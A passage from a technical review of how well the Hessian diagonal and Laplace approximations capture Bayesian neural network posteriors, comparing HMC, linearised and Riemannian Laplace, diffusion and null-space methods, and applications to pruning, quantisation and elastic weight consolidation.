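over c. The minimum is at c² = ‖u‖/‖v‖, where the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. At a MAP estimate with one α for all weights, every active ReLU unit must be balanced in this way. The ratio between its incoming and outgoing curvatures is then no longer arbitrary, but it depends on the prior as well as the data.

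If the prior precision in a network with one hidden layer changes from 25 to 0.25 for the incoming weights and from 25 to 2,500 for the outgoing weights, the MAP estimate moves to the weights with c = 10, but the posterior over functions stays exactly the same. The precisions of the two weights in the table change from 525 each to 5.25 and 52,500, as a change of units requires. The two priors therefore give identical predictions, but the ratio of the two raw curvatures differs between them by a factor of 10,000.

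If the prior precision stays at 25 and training stops at the rescaled weights, the results no longer agree. The incoming weight has a precision of 5 + 25 = 30 and a standard deviation of 0.18, which is 3.7% of its size, compared with 8.7% at the balanced weights. The prior is also no longer negligible, because its share of the precision has risen from 5% to 83%.

### Keeping track of the metric

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) attributes such discrepancies to a missing matrix, the metric G. The metric defines the squared length of a small step δ as δᵀGδ, and we need that length to measure how steep a loss is. Most calculations assume that G is the identity matrix and leave it out, so people often forget to change it when the coordinates change.

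Their example is the loss Σθ_i², which has second derivative 2 for each weight. In the new coordinates ψ = 3θ, automatic differentiation gives 2/9. A step of 1 in θ becomes a step of 3 in ψ, so the metric G must change from 1 to 1/9 to keep the step's length at 1. If H is the Hessian, G⁻¹H is 2 for each weight in both coordinate systems. At a minimum, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

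In a Bayesian neural network, we can use the prior precision as the metric G. For a single weight, G⁻¹ times the data's precision is then N h_ii/α, the ratio that determines whether the prior is negligible. In the example with two matching priors, this ratio is 500/25 = 20 before the rescaling and still 20 after it (5/0.25 and 50,000/2,500).

This doesn't answer Dinh and colleagues completely. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish describing one network in new coordinates from moving to another point in the same coordinates, and they leave the second case to future work. The prior precision is still 25 at the other point, so N h_ii/α changes there.

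They also note that the diagonal of a curvature matrix transforms correctly only if each new coordinate depends on a single old one. ReLU rescaling meets this condition, but mixing weights does not. The earlier precision matrix had diagonal entries of 100 and off-diagonal entries of 95. If we use the sum and difference of the two weights, each divided by √2, as coordinates, the matrix becomes diagonal, with entries 195 and 5. Inverting its diagonal gives the exact variances of the new coordinates, but with the original weights it understated each variance by a factor of about ten.

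Non-linear changes of parameters can also move the peak of the posterior. For 7 heads in 10 tosses and a flat prior on the log-odds, the posterior density of the log-odds peaks where the probability of heads is 0.70, but the density of the probability itself peaks at 0.75. Laplace's method would therefore centre its approximation differently depending on which parameter is used. Kristiadi and colleagues measure density relative to a volume that changes with the metric, which keeps the peak at 0.70.

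They show the practical effect with weight normalisation, which describes a set of weights by its length and direction. They trained one network and calculated its Laplace log marginal likelihood twice, getting −212.7 in ordinary coordinates and −227.1 in normalised ones without correcting for the change. Each value has an uncertainty of about 3.5. Taken at face value, the difference favours one of two descriptions of the same network by nearly two million to one. The printed formula has the wrong sign on the determinant term, so the direction of the difference means little.

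### Equivalent weights lie on a curve

Rescaling a Gaussian can account for a change of units, but a Gaussian can't bend to match the curve that connects equivalent weights. In the example with w₁w₂ = 1, it stretches along the curve's tangent line at (1, 1).

With unit priors, 10,000 examples and the GGN, moving one standard deviation along the line from (1, 1) gives weights of about (1.71, 0.29). Their product is 0.5, so the network's slope is halved and the summed loss rises by about 1,250. With w₁ = 1.71, w₂ would have to be about 0.59 to keep the original slope.

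The tangent model described earlier doesn't have this problem. It replaces w₁w₂ with 1 + δ₁ + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the displacements of the two weights. This sum stays at 1 along the whole line δ₂ = −δ₁, so the model's equivalent weights lie on a straight line.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) uses this difference to explain an old puzzle about random draws from the Laplace Gaussian. The draws often fit the training data badly when the network itself computes the predictions (sampled Laplace), but they fit much better when the tangent model does (linearised Laplace), even though the tangent model looks like a cruder approximation.

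Their definition of equivalence covers any continuous change to the weights that leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, including ReLU rescaling. In a network with many more weights than data, small steps in most directions leave these outputs unchanged to first order. The GGN is zero along those directions, so the prior alone determines how far the draws extend in them.

The first test of this explanation used a small network fitted to a sine curve. Each draw was split into a part along the zero-curvature directions and a part along the others, and the first part caused the poor fit. The second test used a small image classifier, with the GGN calculated from different numbers of examples. As the number of examples rose, the number of zero-curvature directions fell and the draws fitted the training data better. This test is less conclusive, because adding examples also raises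 the precision along all the other directions.

### A diffusion that follows the curve

Roy and colleagues propose replacing one large Gaussian step with many small ones. After each step, their algorithm recalculates the GGN at the new weights, finds the directions with non-zero curvature and takes the next random step only along those. The samples can then follow the curved surface instead of leaving it along a straight tangent. According to the paper, linearised Laplace corresponds to taking one step.

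They compared the methods using a 44,000-weight network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST, and a 270,000-weight residual network on CIFAR-10. Each prediction was the average of 20 draws. The table gives test accuracy, then negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | 15.7%, 3.669 | 9.8%, 4.507 | 71.7%, 0.997 |
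| Linearised Laplace | 93.0%, 0.295 | 86.2%, 0.423 | 86.3%, 0.614 |
| Diffusion | 98.6%, 0.040 | 90.6%, 0.275 | 88.9%, 0.403 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 97.6%, 0.078 | 88.9%, 0.323 | not tested |
| Trained network alone | 98.8%, 0.042 | 90.4%, 0.279 | 91.3%, 0.333 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and several differ from those in the main text. The differences for MNIST are small. For the diffusion, the main text gives an accuracy of 90.5% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.345 on CIFAR-10, and a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 on FashionMNIST. The 0.001 can't be right. The correct label has a probability of at most one half on every misclassified image, so at an error rate of 9.4%, the misclassified images alone contribute at least 0.065.

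Sampled Laplace did no better than chance on FashionMNIST, and the diffusion recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The diffusion's advantage over linearised Laplace is less certain, because Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and used the same value for all three methods. On CIFAR-10, the trained network alone did better than the diffusion in both columns. It also detected unfamiliar images better, scoring 0.878 against 0.862 on photographs of house numbers.

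The diagonal version seems to avoid the underfitting, but it had a separately tuned prior. Roy and colleagues report that it needs a high prior precision to fit well and often becomes almost deterministic. The diagonal version also gained less from linearisation, because the diagonal matrix doesn't share the full GGN's zero-curvature directions.

They motivate the method by stating that the true posterior assigns the same density to all weights that represent the same function. The likelihood has this property, but a posterior with a fixed Gaussian prior does not, as the factor of e³⁰⁶ above shows. The difference affects the variance of individual weights. The diffusion leaves out movement along the curve of equivalent weights, whereas the true posterior spreads along it as far as the prior allows. In the example with w₁w₂ = 1, the diffusion would give each weight a variance below 0.0001,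 while the exact value on that branch is about 0.23.

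## How well does curvature match posteriors obtained by sampling?

In the example with w₁w₂ = 1, numerical integration gives the exact variance of each weight, so we can measure the error of each approximation. A real network with hundreds of thousands of weights has too many to integrate over, so the reference has to come from a sampler, an algorithm that generates sets of weights in proportion to their posterior density.

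### A direct test

A direct test would take one weight at a time and compare 1/(N h_ii + α) with that weight's conditional and marginal variances.

We can calculate the conditional variance of weight i without a sampler. We hold the other weights at their trained values, calculate the posterior density at about 30 values of weight i, and integrate. For 1,000 randomly chosen weights, this takes about 30,000 passes through the training data.

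We need posterior samples to estimate the marginal variance. With n independent samples and a roughly Gaussian marginal, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/n), or about 9% for 240 samples. That is precise enough to check the curvature-based estimate, because correlations and flat directions can make it wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Choosing which posterior to sample is harder. Swapping two hidden units changes neither the network's function nor the density of a Gaussian prior with a single α. Under the complete posterior, the weight from a given input to hidden unit 1 therefore has the same variance as the weight from that input to hidden unit 50. The Hessian entries for these two weights usually differ at any trained network, so they can't both correspond to that variance, even if every peak is Gaussian. A fair test would compare the curvature at a peak with samples from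 the region around that peak.

The studies below cover parts of this test. Comparisons of posterior samples with Gaussians fitted to them have used small networks, with about 1,000 weights in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues on depth and about 150 in another study.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a ResNet

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posteriors of much larger networks. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the posterior's energy surface. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the finite step size. Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set.

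Their main network was a ResNet-20, which they sampled on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They also sampled an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on IMDB film reviews. In the ResNet, they replaced batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately, and ReLU with a smooth activation. The identity that makes the Hessian diagonal equal to the GGN diagonal therefore doesn't hold for this network.

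They chose the length of each trajectory from the width of the prior. For a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a particle completes a quarter of an oscillation in time πσ/2, which gives an independent sample. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps, more than twice the number of passes in the conditional test above. Three chains, each with 240 samples plus 50 discarded ones, used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

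Using the prior's width makes sense only if the posterior is about as wide. Izmailov and colleagues argue that in large networks "the prior tends to determine the scale of the posterior". To check this, they calculated each weight's standard deviation across the samples. It was close to the prior's for most weights and significantly larger for a few.

A Laplace approximation based on the GGN can't reproduce the larger values, because it never gives a weight more variance than the prior does. Under a non-Gaussian posterior, a weight's variance can exceed its prior variance, as in the example with w₁w₂ = 1, where each weight had a posterior variance of 1.43 and a prior variance of 1.

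The weights whose posterior widths are close to the prior's are harder to interpret. The ResNet's prior precision is α = 5, so 1/(N h_ii + α) is within about 10% of the prior variance only if h_ii is below roughly 0.000012. Most weights may have curvatures that small, or their curvatures may be much larger while their marginal variances stay close to the prior's, as in the earlier example of 1,000 weights that share one steep direction.

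Plots of the posterior density give some support to the second explanation. Izmailov and colleagues calculated the density on planes through three samples. For the ResNet, the likelihood dominated the density on these planes, so the data must rule out many combinations of weights even though most individual weights vary about as much as they do under the prior. For the LSTM, which has many more weights than training examples, the prior dominated. Calculating the Hessian diagonal for a few hundred of the ResNet's weights would help determine which explanation is right.

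### Mixing in predictions and in weights

A sampler has mixed well if chains that start in different places produce the same distribution. Izmailov and colleagues measured this with R̂, which compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within a chain. A value of 1 means that pooling does not raise the variance. With three chains, a value of 1.1 in their definition means that pooling raises it by about 7%.

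R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. For those weights, neither one chain nor all three give a reliable variance for the complete posterior. A single chain could still provide a reference variance for the region it explored, if it had mixed within that region.

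Izmailov and colleagues also varied the prior variance, using shorter runs of 40 samples, and found that a wide range of values gave good results. A very narrow prior hurt performance, but every setting they tried did better than ordinary training. They suggest that broad priors favour networks that make very confident predictions, with probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that even larger weights hardly change them. The individual networks may be overconfident, but their average can still be well calibrated because the networks disagree.

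If the prior largely sets the width of the posterior, changing the prior changes the variances of most weights while the predictions stay nearly the same. Good predictions are then weak evidence that a method has the right variances.

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with methods that need less computation, but they didn't include the Laplace approximation. Of the methods they tested, mean-field variational inference is the most similar to a diagonal Laplace approximation, since both would give the conditional variances if the posterior were Gaussian. In the table, agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. The last column is the average total variation distance between their predicted probabilities.

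| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Mean-field inference came closer to HMC than a single network did, but not as close as an ensemble of separately trained networks. However, closeness to HMC doesn't guarantee accuracy on corrupted versions of the test images, where HMC's own accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 75.4% for mean-field inference.

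### Several peaks or one connected region

The ResNet's posterior had three apparently separate peaks on the plane through three samples from a single chain, with one sample in each peak. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the chain explored a region with a complicated, non-convex shape, which a single Gaussian would mostly miss.

Peaks that look separate on a plane through weight space may belong to one connected region. For example, if weights fit the data perfectly whenever w₁w₂ = 1, then (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the same curve of perfect fits. At their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.56 and the summed loss for 10,000 examples is about 1,580 higher, so a plot of the posterior along the straight line between them would show two isolated peaks. Such a connection may explain why one HMC chain could produce such varied predictions, since HMC is very unlikely to jump between peaks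 that are isolated in the full weight space.

If a posterior does have several isolated Gaussian peaks, it is natural to use one Laplace Gaussian for each. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, weight each Gaussian by the posterior density at its peak times the volume the Gaussian covers. They prove that the distance between this mixture and the posterior shrinks as 1/√N for a fixed number of peaks.

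These theorems require the curvature at every minimum to exceed a fixed positive value in all directions. A network with exactly flat directions fails this condition, because the only curvature of the mean regularised loss along them is the prior's α/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Even without flat directions, the explicit bound becomes small only when N is much larger than about d³, where d is the number of weights, ignoring constants that depend on the model. For a ResNet-20, d³ is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

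In a mixture, a weight's overall variance depends on the distance between peaks as well as the variance within each peak, but the curvature can supply only the variance within a peak. Suppose a weight has two equally likely peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its variance is 0.0001 within either peak but 1.0001 overall.

In *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025) deliberately sample around one solution. They add a quadratic penalty that keeps the weights close to the trained network, and a box whose edges the sampler rarely reaches. Their sampler uses batches of data instead of the whole training set, and goes through each sequence of batches forwards and then backwards so that some of the errors cancel. Sampling took 40 epochs, twice as long as training.

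Four chains started near the same solution soon reached the same level of training loss, and R̂ for the loss was close to 1 in 16 repetitions. On three image data sets, ensembles of these samples were much better calibrated and slightly more accurate than ordinary ensembles with the same number of trained networks.

Such a sampler could provide the local reference for a direct test. The penalty's standard deviation of 0.14 per weight adds 50 to every precision, so the Laplace approximation would predict a variance of 1/(N h_ii + α + 50). We would also need R̂ for the weights themselves, because the loss can settle while weights are still drifting along flat directions.

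### Gaussian marginals without a Gaussian posterior

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, looked at the shapes of the marginals in a much smaller network, with one input, one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and about 150 weights. They trained it on 80 noisy points from a cubic curve, with a gap in the middle, and ran HMC for 50,000 iterations.

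Histograms of individual weights looked close to Gaussian. Yao and colleagues then fitted a multivariate Gaussian with the mean and full covariance matrix of the HMC samples. Predictions from draws of this Gaussian were very different from HMC's in both mean and variance. The Gaussian had the correct variance for every weight and correlation for every pair, up to sampling error, so it must have missed more complicated dependence between the weights.

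For example, let w₁ have a standard Gaussian distribution and let w₂ equal either w₁ or −w₁ with equal probability. Both weights have Gaussian marginals and they are uncorrelated, but they always have the same magnitude. In a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, they would be independent.

The result casts doubt on predictions from a Laplace Gaussian, since even a Gaussian fitted to the samples failed. Yao and colleagues never used the Hessian, so we can't tell from their result whether it would have given the right variances. If the chain visited several peaks, the sample covariance would also include the distances between those peaks.

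The same experiment gives another reason to be careful with predictive scores. Probabilistic backpropagation, which needs less computation than HMC, had a better average test log-likelihood (−0.25 against −0.42), although its 95% intervals were only about two-thirds as wide. It scored better because the true curve happened to pass through the middle of the gap, where HMC's predictions were correctly uncertain. On a second curve that suited the prior better, HMC scored −1.40 and mean-field variational inference −41.1.

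### Why do draws from the Laplace Gaussian predict badly?

Researchers usually test Laplace approximations by how well they predict. Weights drawn from the Gaussian often predict much worse than the trained network, as in the experiments by Roy and colleagues.

Bergamin and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the posterior, because the Gaussian can put probability where the loss is high. Their simplest example is logistic regression on two classes that a straight line can separate, where some draws from the Gaussian are poor classifiers. The same problem arises with the coin that landed heads ten times out of ten. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the Laplace Gaussian has mean 5.25 and variance 16.1, so it gives a probability of about 10% that the coin favours tails, compared with about 0.002% under the exact posterior.

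The other explanation is that a Gaussian built from the GGN describes the weights of the tangent model, not those of the network. Bergamin and colleagues credit this justification to Khan and colleagues (2019) and Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021). It implies that the tangent model should also make the predictions. The outputs at x then have covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs at the trained weights and Σ is the covariance of the Gaussian.

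We can see the difference with w₁w₂ = 1, unit priors and 10,000 examples. The GGN gives each weight a variance of 0.5 and the two weights a correlation very close to −1. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the network's slope, w₁w₂. The slope's exact posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01.

| Method | Variance of each weight | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| GGN, drawn weights in the network | 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.71 |
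| GGN, drawn weights in the tangent model | 0.5 | 1 ± 0.01 |
| Diagonal only, drawn weights in the network | 0.0001 | 1 ± 0.014 |
| Exact posterior, one branch | 0.23 | 1 ± 0.01 |

The tangent model fixes the predictions without changing the weight covariance, which is still too large by a factor of about two. The diagonal approximation also predicts fairly well, although its variances are far too small. The quality of the predictions therefore doesn't prove whether the variances are right.

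The two explanations apply to different cases. Logistic regression is already linear in its weights, so linearising it changes nothing. Its draws go wrong only because the posterior isn't Gaussian. In the product example, the tangent model's posterior is exactly Gaussian, and the draws go wrong because the network isn't linear in its weights. A deep classifier can have both problems.

### Following the shape of the loss

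Bergamin and colleagues replace the straight step from the trained weights with a curved path. They draw a displacement from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and use it as the initial velocity of a geodesic, a path that is as short as possible between nearby points. To measure length they use the metric

M = I + ggᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the regularised loss. Under this metric a step that climbs the loss is longer than one on level ground, so the path bends away from slopes. Each draw requires solving a differential equation, which makes the method expensive for large networks and data sets.

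The table gives accuracy, then negative log-likelihood, with the prior precision tuned after training. The first problem is to separate two classes of points in a plane. The image classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on 5,000 examples.

| Method | Points in a plane | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 86.7%, 0.333 | 95.0%, 0.167 | 79.9%, 0.541 |
| Laplace draws | 59.5%, 0.678 | 88.7%, 0.871 | 74.9%, 1.026 |
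| Linearised Laplace | 87.0%, 0.325 | 94.9%, 0.204 | 79.9%, 0.549 |
| Riemannian Laplace | 87.6%, 0.287 | 96.7%, 0.115 | 83.3%, 0.472 |

Linearisation restores predictions to about the level of the trained network, and the Riemannian version improves on that. Without tuning of the prior, the Riemannian version did just as well on the two-dimensional data, while the accuracy of ordinary Laplace samples fell to 48.9%.

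A later comparison only partly confirms these gains. In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) tested the same methods with other networks. The Riemannian version again had a lower negative log-likelihood than linearised Laplace on all six small tabular data sets that both papers used. But it did worse on MNIST, scoring 1.11 against 0.96 for linearised Laplace. Its score there was almost ten times the value in the table. Reichlin and colleagues say that their scores for Laplace methods are worse than in other studies, and that these methods are sensitive to network size and the quality of the trained solution.

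Plain Laplace draws had a negative log-likelihood of 2.42 on MNIST, worse than the 2.30 of a classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. Their calibration error was still among the lowest in the comparison, at 4.8%. Calibration error can be low despite this kind of failure, because a classifier that always reports 10% confidence and is right 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

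Starting from the trained weights, Reichlin and colleagues' method takes a small step in a random direction, runs several steps of gradient descent to bring the loss back down, and repeats. A second network then learns to generate similar weights directly. The method had the best negative log-likelihood in their tests on MNIST (0.12) and on CIFAR-10 (0.70), where they treated only the last two layers as uncertain. An ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.17 and 1.55.

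The spread of these weights depends on the size and number of the random steps, which the user chooses. The procedure doesn't ensure that weights appear in proportion to their posterior density, so their variances can't be used to test how well the curvature matches the posterior.

### Keeping only the directions that change nothing

A simpler approach is a null-space method, which gives the weights variance only along directions in which the GGN is zero. In the tangent model, no draw changes the predictions on the training data, so the draws can't underfit. The diffusion by Roy and colleagues does the opposite, moving only along directions with non-zero curvature.

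The covariance matrix is P/α, where P projects onto the null space. The covariance of the GGN Laplace approximation approaches the same matrix as N goes to infinity with G and α fixed, because the variance along every curved direction goes to zero. In the example with 1,000 weights and one steep direction, each weight has a variance of 0.03996, which matches its Laplace marginal variance to four significant figures.

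The method can start with a random vector and, for each batch of training data in turn, remove the part that would change the tangent model's outputs on that batch. Repeating the cycle brings the vector closer and closer to the null space for the whole data set, so the method doesn't need to store P.

A straight step along a null direction can still change the network's outputs, as in the example with w₁w₂ = 1. The guarantee is exact only for the tangent model, but it holds approximately in the network for small steps.

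### A tube around a low-loss path

The method in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) finds the 30 directions of highest curvature at the trained weights, then builds a path of 40 points that starts at right angles to them. To draw a sample, it picks a random point on the path and adds Gaussian noise along the 30 directions. The results below are averages over five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100.

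| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Trained network with temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 |
| Last-layer Laplace, drawn weights | 72.4% | 1.356 | 0.262 |
| Last-layer Laplace, linearised | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 |
| Tube | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 |

The linearised last-layer approximation does worse here, but linearisation can't be the cause, because a last linear layer is already linear in its weights and its tangent model is the network itself. The gap must come from something else, such as the way each version averages its predictions. Both versions used a prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood. When David tuned it on held-out data instead, the best value was 10,000, which removes nearly all of the posterior's width and leaves the trained network.

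The tube gives the best scores in the table, but its widths aren't Bayesian variances. It combines the curvature of the mean loss with a prior precision fitted on a different scale, then multiplies the noise by a factor tuned on held-out data. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only the network's overall confidence, achieves most of the improvement in log-likelihood on its own. In a separate comparison, noise along random directions gave slightly better log-likelihood but worse calibration than noise along high-curvature directions.

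In one of David's checks, the 30 directions of highest curvature had rotated by the end of the path by an average of 71 degrees from those carried along from the start. The Laplace approximation treats the loss as quadratic, but a quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere, so the loss was clearly not quadratic over that distance. Recalculating the directions along the way nevertheless made little difference to the predictions.

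### The scatter of ordinary training

The weights also fluctuate during training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because each step uses only a batch of the data. The distribution of these fluctuating weights generally differs from the posterior, even when the loss is exactly quadratic. Some methods still treat the weights as posterior samples, and Izmailov and colleagues cite work by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei from 2017 as an example.

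Consider one weight with curvature h, weight decay λ, learning rate η and batch size M, and let F be the variance of its gradient from one example to another. The update pulls the weight back towards the minimum by a fraction η(h + λ) and adds noise with variance η²F/M. For small learning rates, these balance when the variance of the weight is

ηF / (2M(h + λ)).

The learning rate and batch size affect this variance, but neither appears in the posterior. If the model's probabilities are right, F equals h, and without weight decay the variance is η/(2M) for every weight, whatever its curvature.

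Weight decay can even reverse the order of the weights. The table uses the running example with N = 50,000, λ = 0.0005, α = 25, a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 256 and F = h.

| h | Variance of SGD | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00019 | 0.0019 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000038 | 0.039 |

The flatter weight has about 20 times the posterior variance of the steeper one but only a fiftieth of the scatter, because the data barely affect it and so add hardly any noise to its updates. Its scatter also takes about 100 epochs to settle, so a shorter run would partly measure the weight's drift.

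SGLD corrects this by matching its added noise to the step size. With step size ε, it moves the weight downhill by ε/2 times the slope of the posterior's energy and adds Gaussian noise with variance ε. For a small ε and exact gradients, this gives the correct variance, 1/(N h + α). Using batches adds further noise, which is why Izmailov and colleagues use the full data set and accept or reject each HMC step.

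SWAG fits its Gaussian to the spread of the SGD iterates, so its widths must depend on the learning rate and batch size. In David's tests on CIFAR-100, the diagonal version had a negative log-likelihood of 1.040 and a calibration error of 0.096, the same as the trained network alone.

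## Which uses of the Hessian diagonal does the approximation support?

Many methods that use the Hessian diagonal don't need the posterior variance of a weight. To delete weights, we only need to estimate how much the loss would rise without each one. To protect what a network learned earlier, we need the weights' relative precisions, and we can tune the overall scale. Error bars on predictions require more because they depend on the absolute size of the variances.

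### Deleting weights

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. If weight i changes by δ and the others stay fixed, the mean loss changes by approximately

g_i δ + ½ h_ii δ²,

where g_i is the slope of the loss. Deleting the weight means setting δ = −w_i. LeCun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990) assumes that the slope is zero and ranks weights by the remaining term, ½ h_ii w_i². The method deletes the weights with the lowest scores, retrains the network and repeats.

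Computing the score doesn't require a prior, and including N would only multiply every score by the same number. The posterior doesn't have to be Gaussian, provided that the parabola fits the loss between w_i and zero. For weights with high curvature, this condition can be stricter than the condition for approximating the posterior. With 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.001 in the mean loss is a rise of 50 in the summed loss, which corresponds to a distance of ten conditional standard deviations. The condition is looser for a weight of 0.02 with almost no curvature, because its distance to zero is only a tenth of the running example's prior standard deviation of 0.2.

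With weight decay, the assumption of zero slope is slightly wrong. At the MAP estimate the loss has slope −λw_i, so deleting the weight adds λw_i² to the loss. With λ = 0.0005, this term raises the score by 10% when h_ii = 0.01 and doubles it when h_ii = 0.001.

Correlations cause larger errors. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (1993), Hassibi and Stork delete a weight and adjust the others to limit the damage. If K is the Hessian of the summed loss, the smallest possible rise is

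w_i² / (2 (K⁻¹)_ii).

With a flat prior, (K⁻¹)_ii is the marginal variance of weight i, so Optimal Brain Surgeon measures a weight's distance from zero in marginal standard deviations, while Optimal Brain Damage uses conditional standard deviations. The table compares the two methods on the earlier example, in which weights 1 and 2 each have precision 100, with an off-diagonal entry of 95 between them, and weight 3 has precision 50 and is uncorrelated with either. All three weights equal 0.3.

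| Deleted weight | Rise with the others fixed | Rise after adjusting the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Pruning by diagonal score would delete weight 3 first, although deleting weight 1 and raising weight 2 by 0.285 does much less harm. Adding the diagonal scores of weights 1 and 2 gives a predicted rise of 9 if we delete both, but the actual rise is 17.55. It would be 0.45 if the two weights had opposite signs.

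Hassibi and Stork removed between 62% and 90% of the weights from small networks trained on three logic problems. Their method needs the inverse Hessian, which is too large to compute for a whole modern network.

### Rounding weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. If the values are a distance s_i apart, the rounding error is roughly uniform and has variance s_i²/12. For independent errors, the average rise in a quadratic loss is

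(1/24) Σ_i h_ii s_i².

The off-diagonal entries drop out because the product of two independent errors averages to zero. The diagonal therefore gives the right average even if the weights are strongly correlated, so this kind of quantisation is an unusually good use of it.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of bits among the weights. The best spacing is proportional to 1/√h_ii, so a weight with four times the curvature should get one more bit. With a negligible prior, this spacing is proportional to the conditional standard deviation. The posterior can be wrong without affecting this use. In the quartic example, with loss w⁴ and 10,000 examples, the Laplace variance was nearly 300 times too large, but moving the weight by 0.02 from its minimum would raise the mean loss by only 0.00000016. The zero curvature is therefore a correct sign that the weight is safe to round to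 that accuracy.

Accounting for correlations between weights can improve on independent rounding, because errors in correlated weights can cancel. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon correction to adjust those it hasn't rounded yet. It avoids the full Hessian of the language model's loss by instead minimizing the squared change in each layer's outputs on a small sample of text. This squared change is exactly quadratic in the layer's weights, and its slope is zero at the original weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, all outputs share one curvature matrix of about 17 million entries, which takes up 67 megabytes.

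Frantar and colleagues reduced models with 175 billion weights to three or four bits per weight in about four GPU hours, with little loss of accuracy. SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies similar corrections to pruning and can delete at least half the weights of models this large without retraining. Wanda (Sun and colleagues, 2023) scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input across the sample, and doesn't correct the remaining weights. Its score ranks weights in the same order as w_i² times the diagonal entry. Sun and colleagues reported results competitive with methods that update the remaining weights.

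These methods don't require the language model to be at a minimum. The layer's curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues, even if the model's own Hessian has large negative ones. But the matrix depends only on the inputs, not on labels, so its inverse isn't a posterior covariance for the language model's weights.

### Learning one task after another

A network that learns task A and then trains only on task B usually loses its ability to do task A. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits this by using the posterior from task A as the prior for task B. With a diagonal Laplace approximation, and leaving out the original prior, training on task B minimises

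N_B L_B(θ) + (N_A/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²,

where θ_A is the solution to task A and F_i is the Fisher information for weight i on task A. For one weight with a quadratic loss, the result is an average of the two tasks' best values, weighted by precision. If the best values are 0.5 for task A and −0.5 for task B and both precisions are 500, the weight ends at 0. If task A's precision is only 5, it ends at −0.49.

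Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, with a tuned multiplier in place of N_A. They set the multiplier to 400 for a series of Atari games. If the software averages task B's loss over examples, the Bayesian value of the multiplier is N_A/N_B.

The first test of EWC used permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight better preserved performance on the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in sequence and kept high accuracy on all of them. The failure of the equal penalty is good evidence that the relative sizes of the Fisher entries contain useful information.

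On sets of ten Atari games, with the score for each game capped at 1 (human level), agents without EWC never reached a total score of 1 across the ten games. Agents with EWC learned several games but did worse than ten separate networks.

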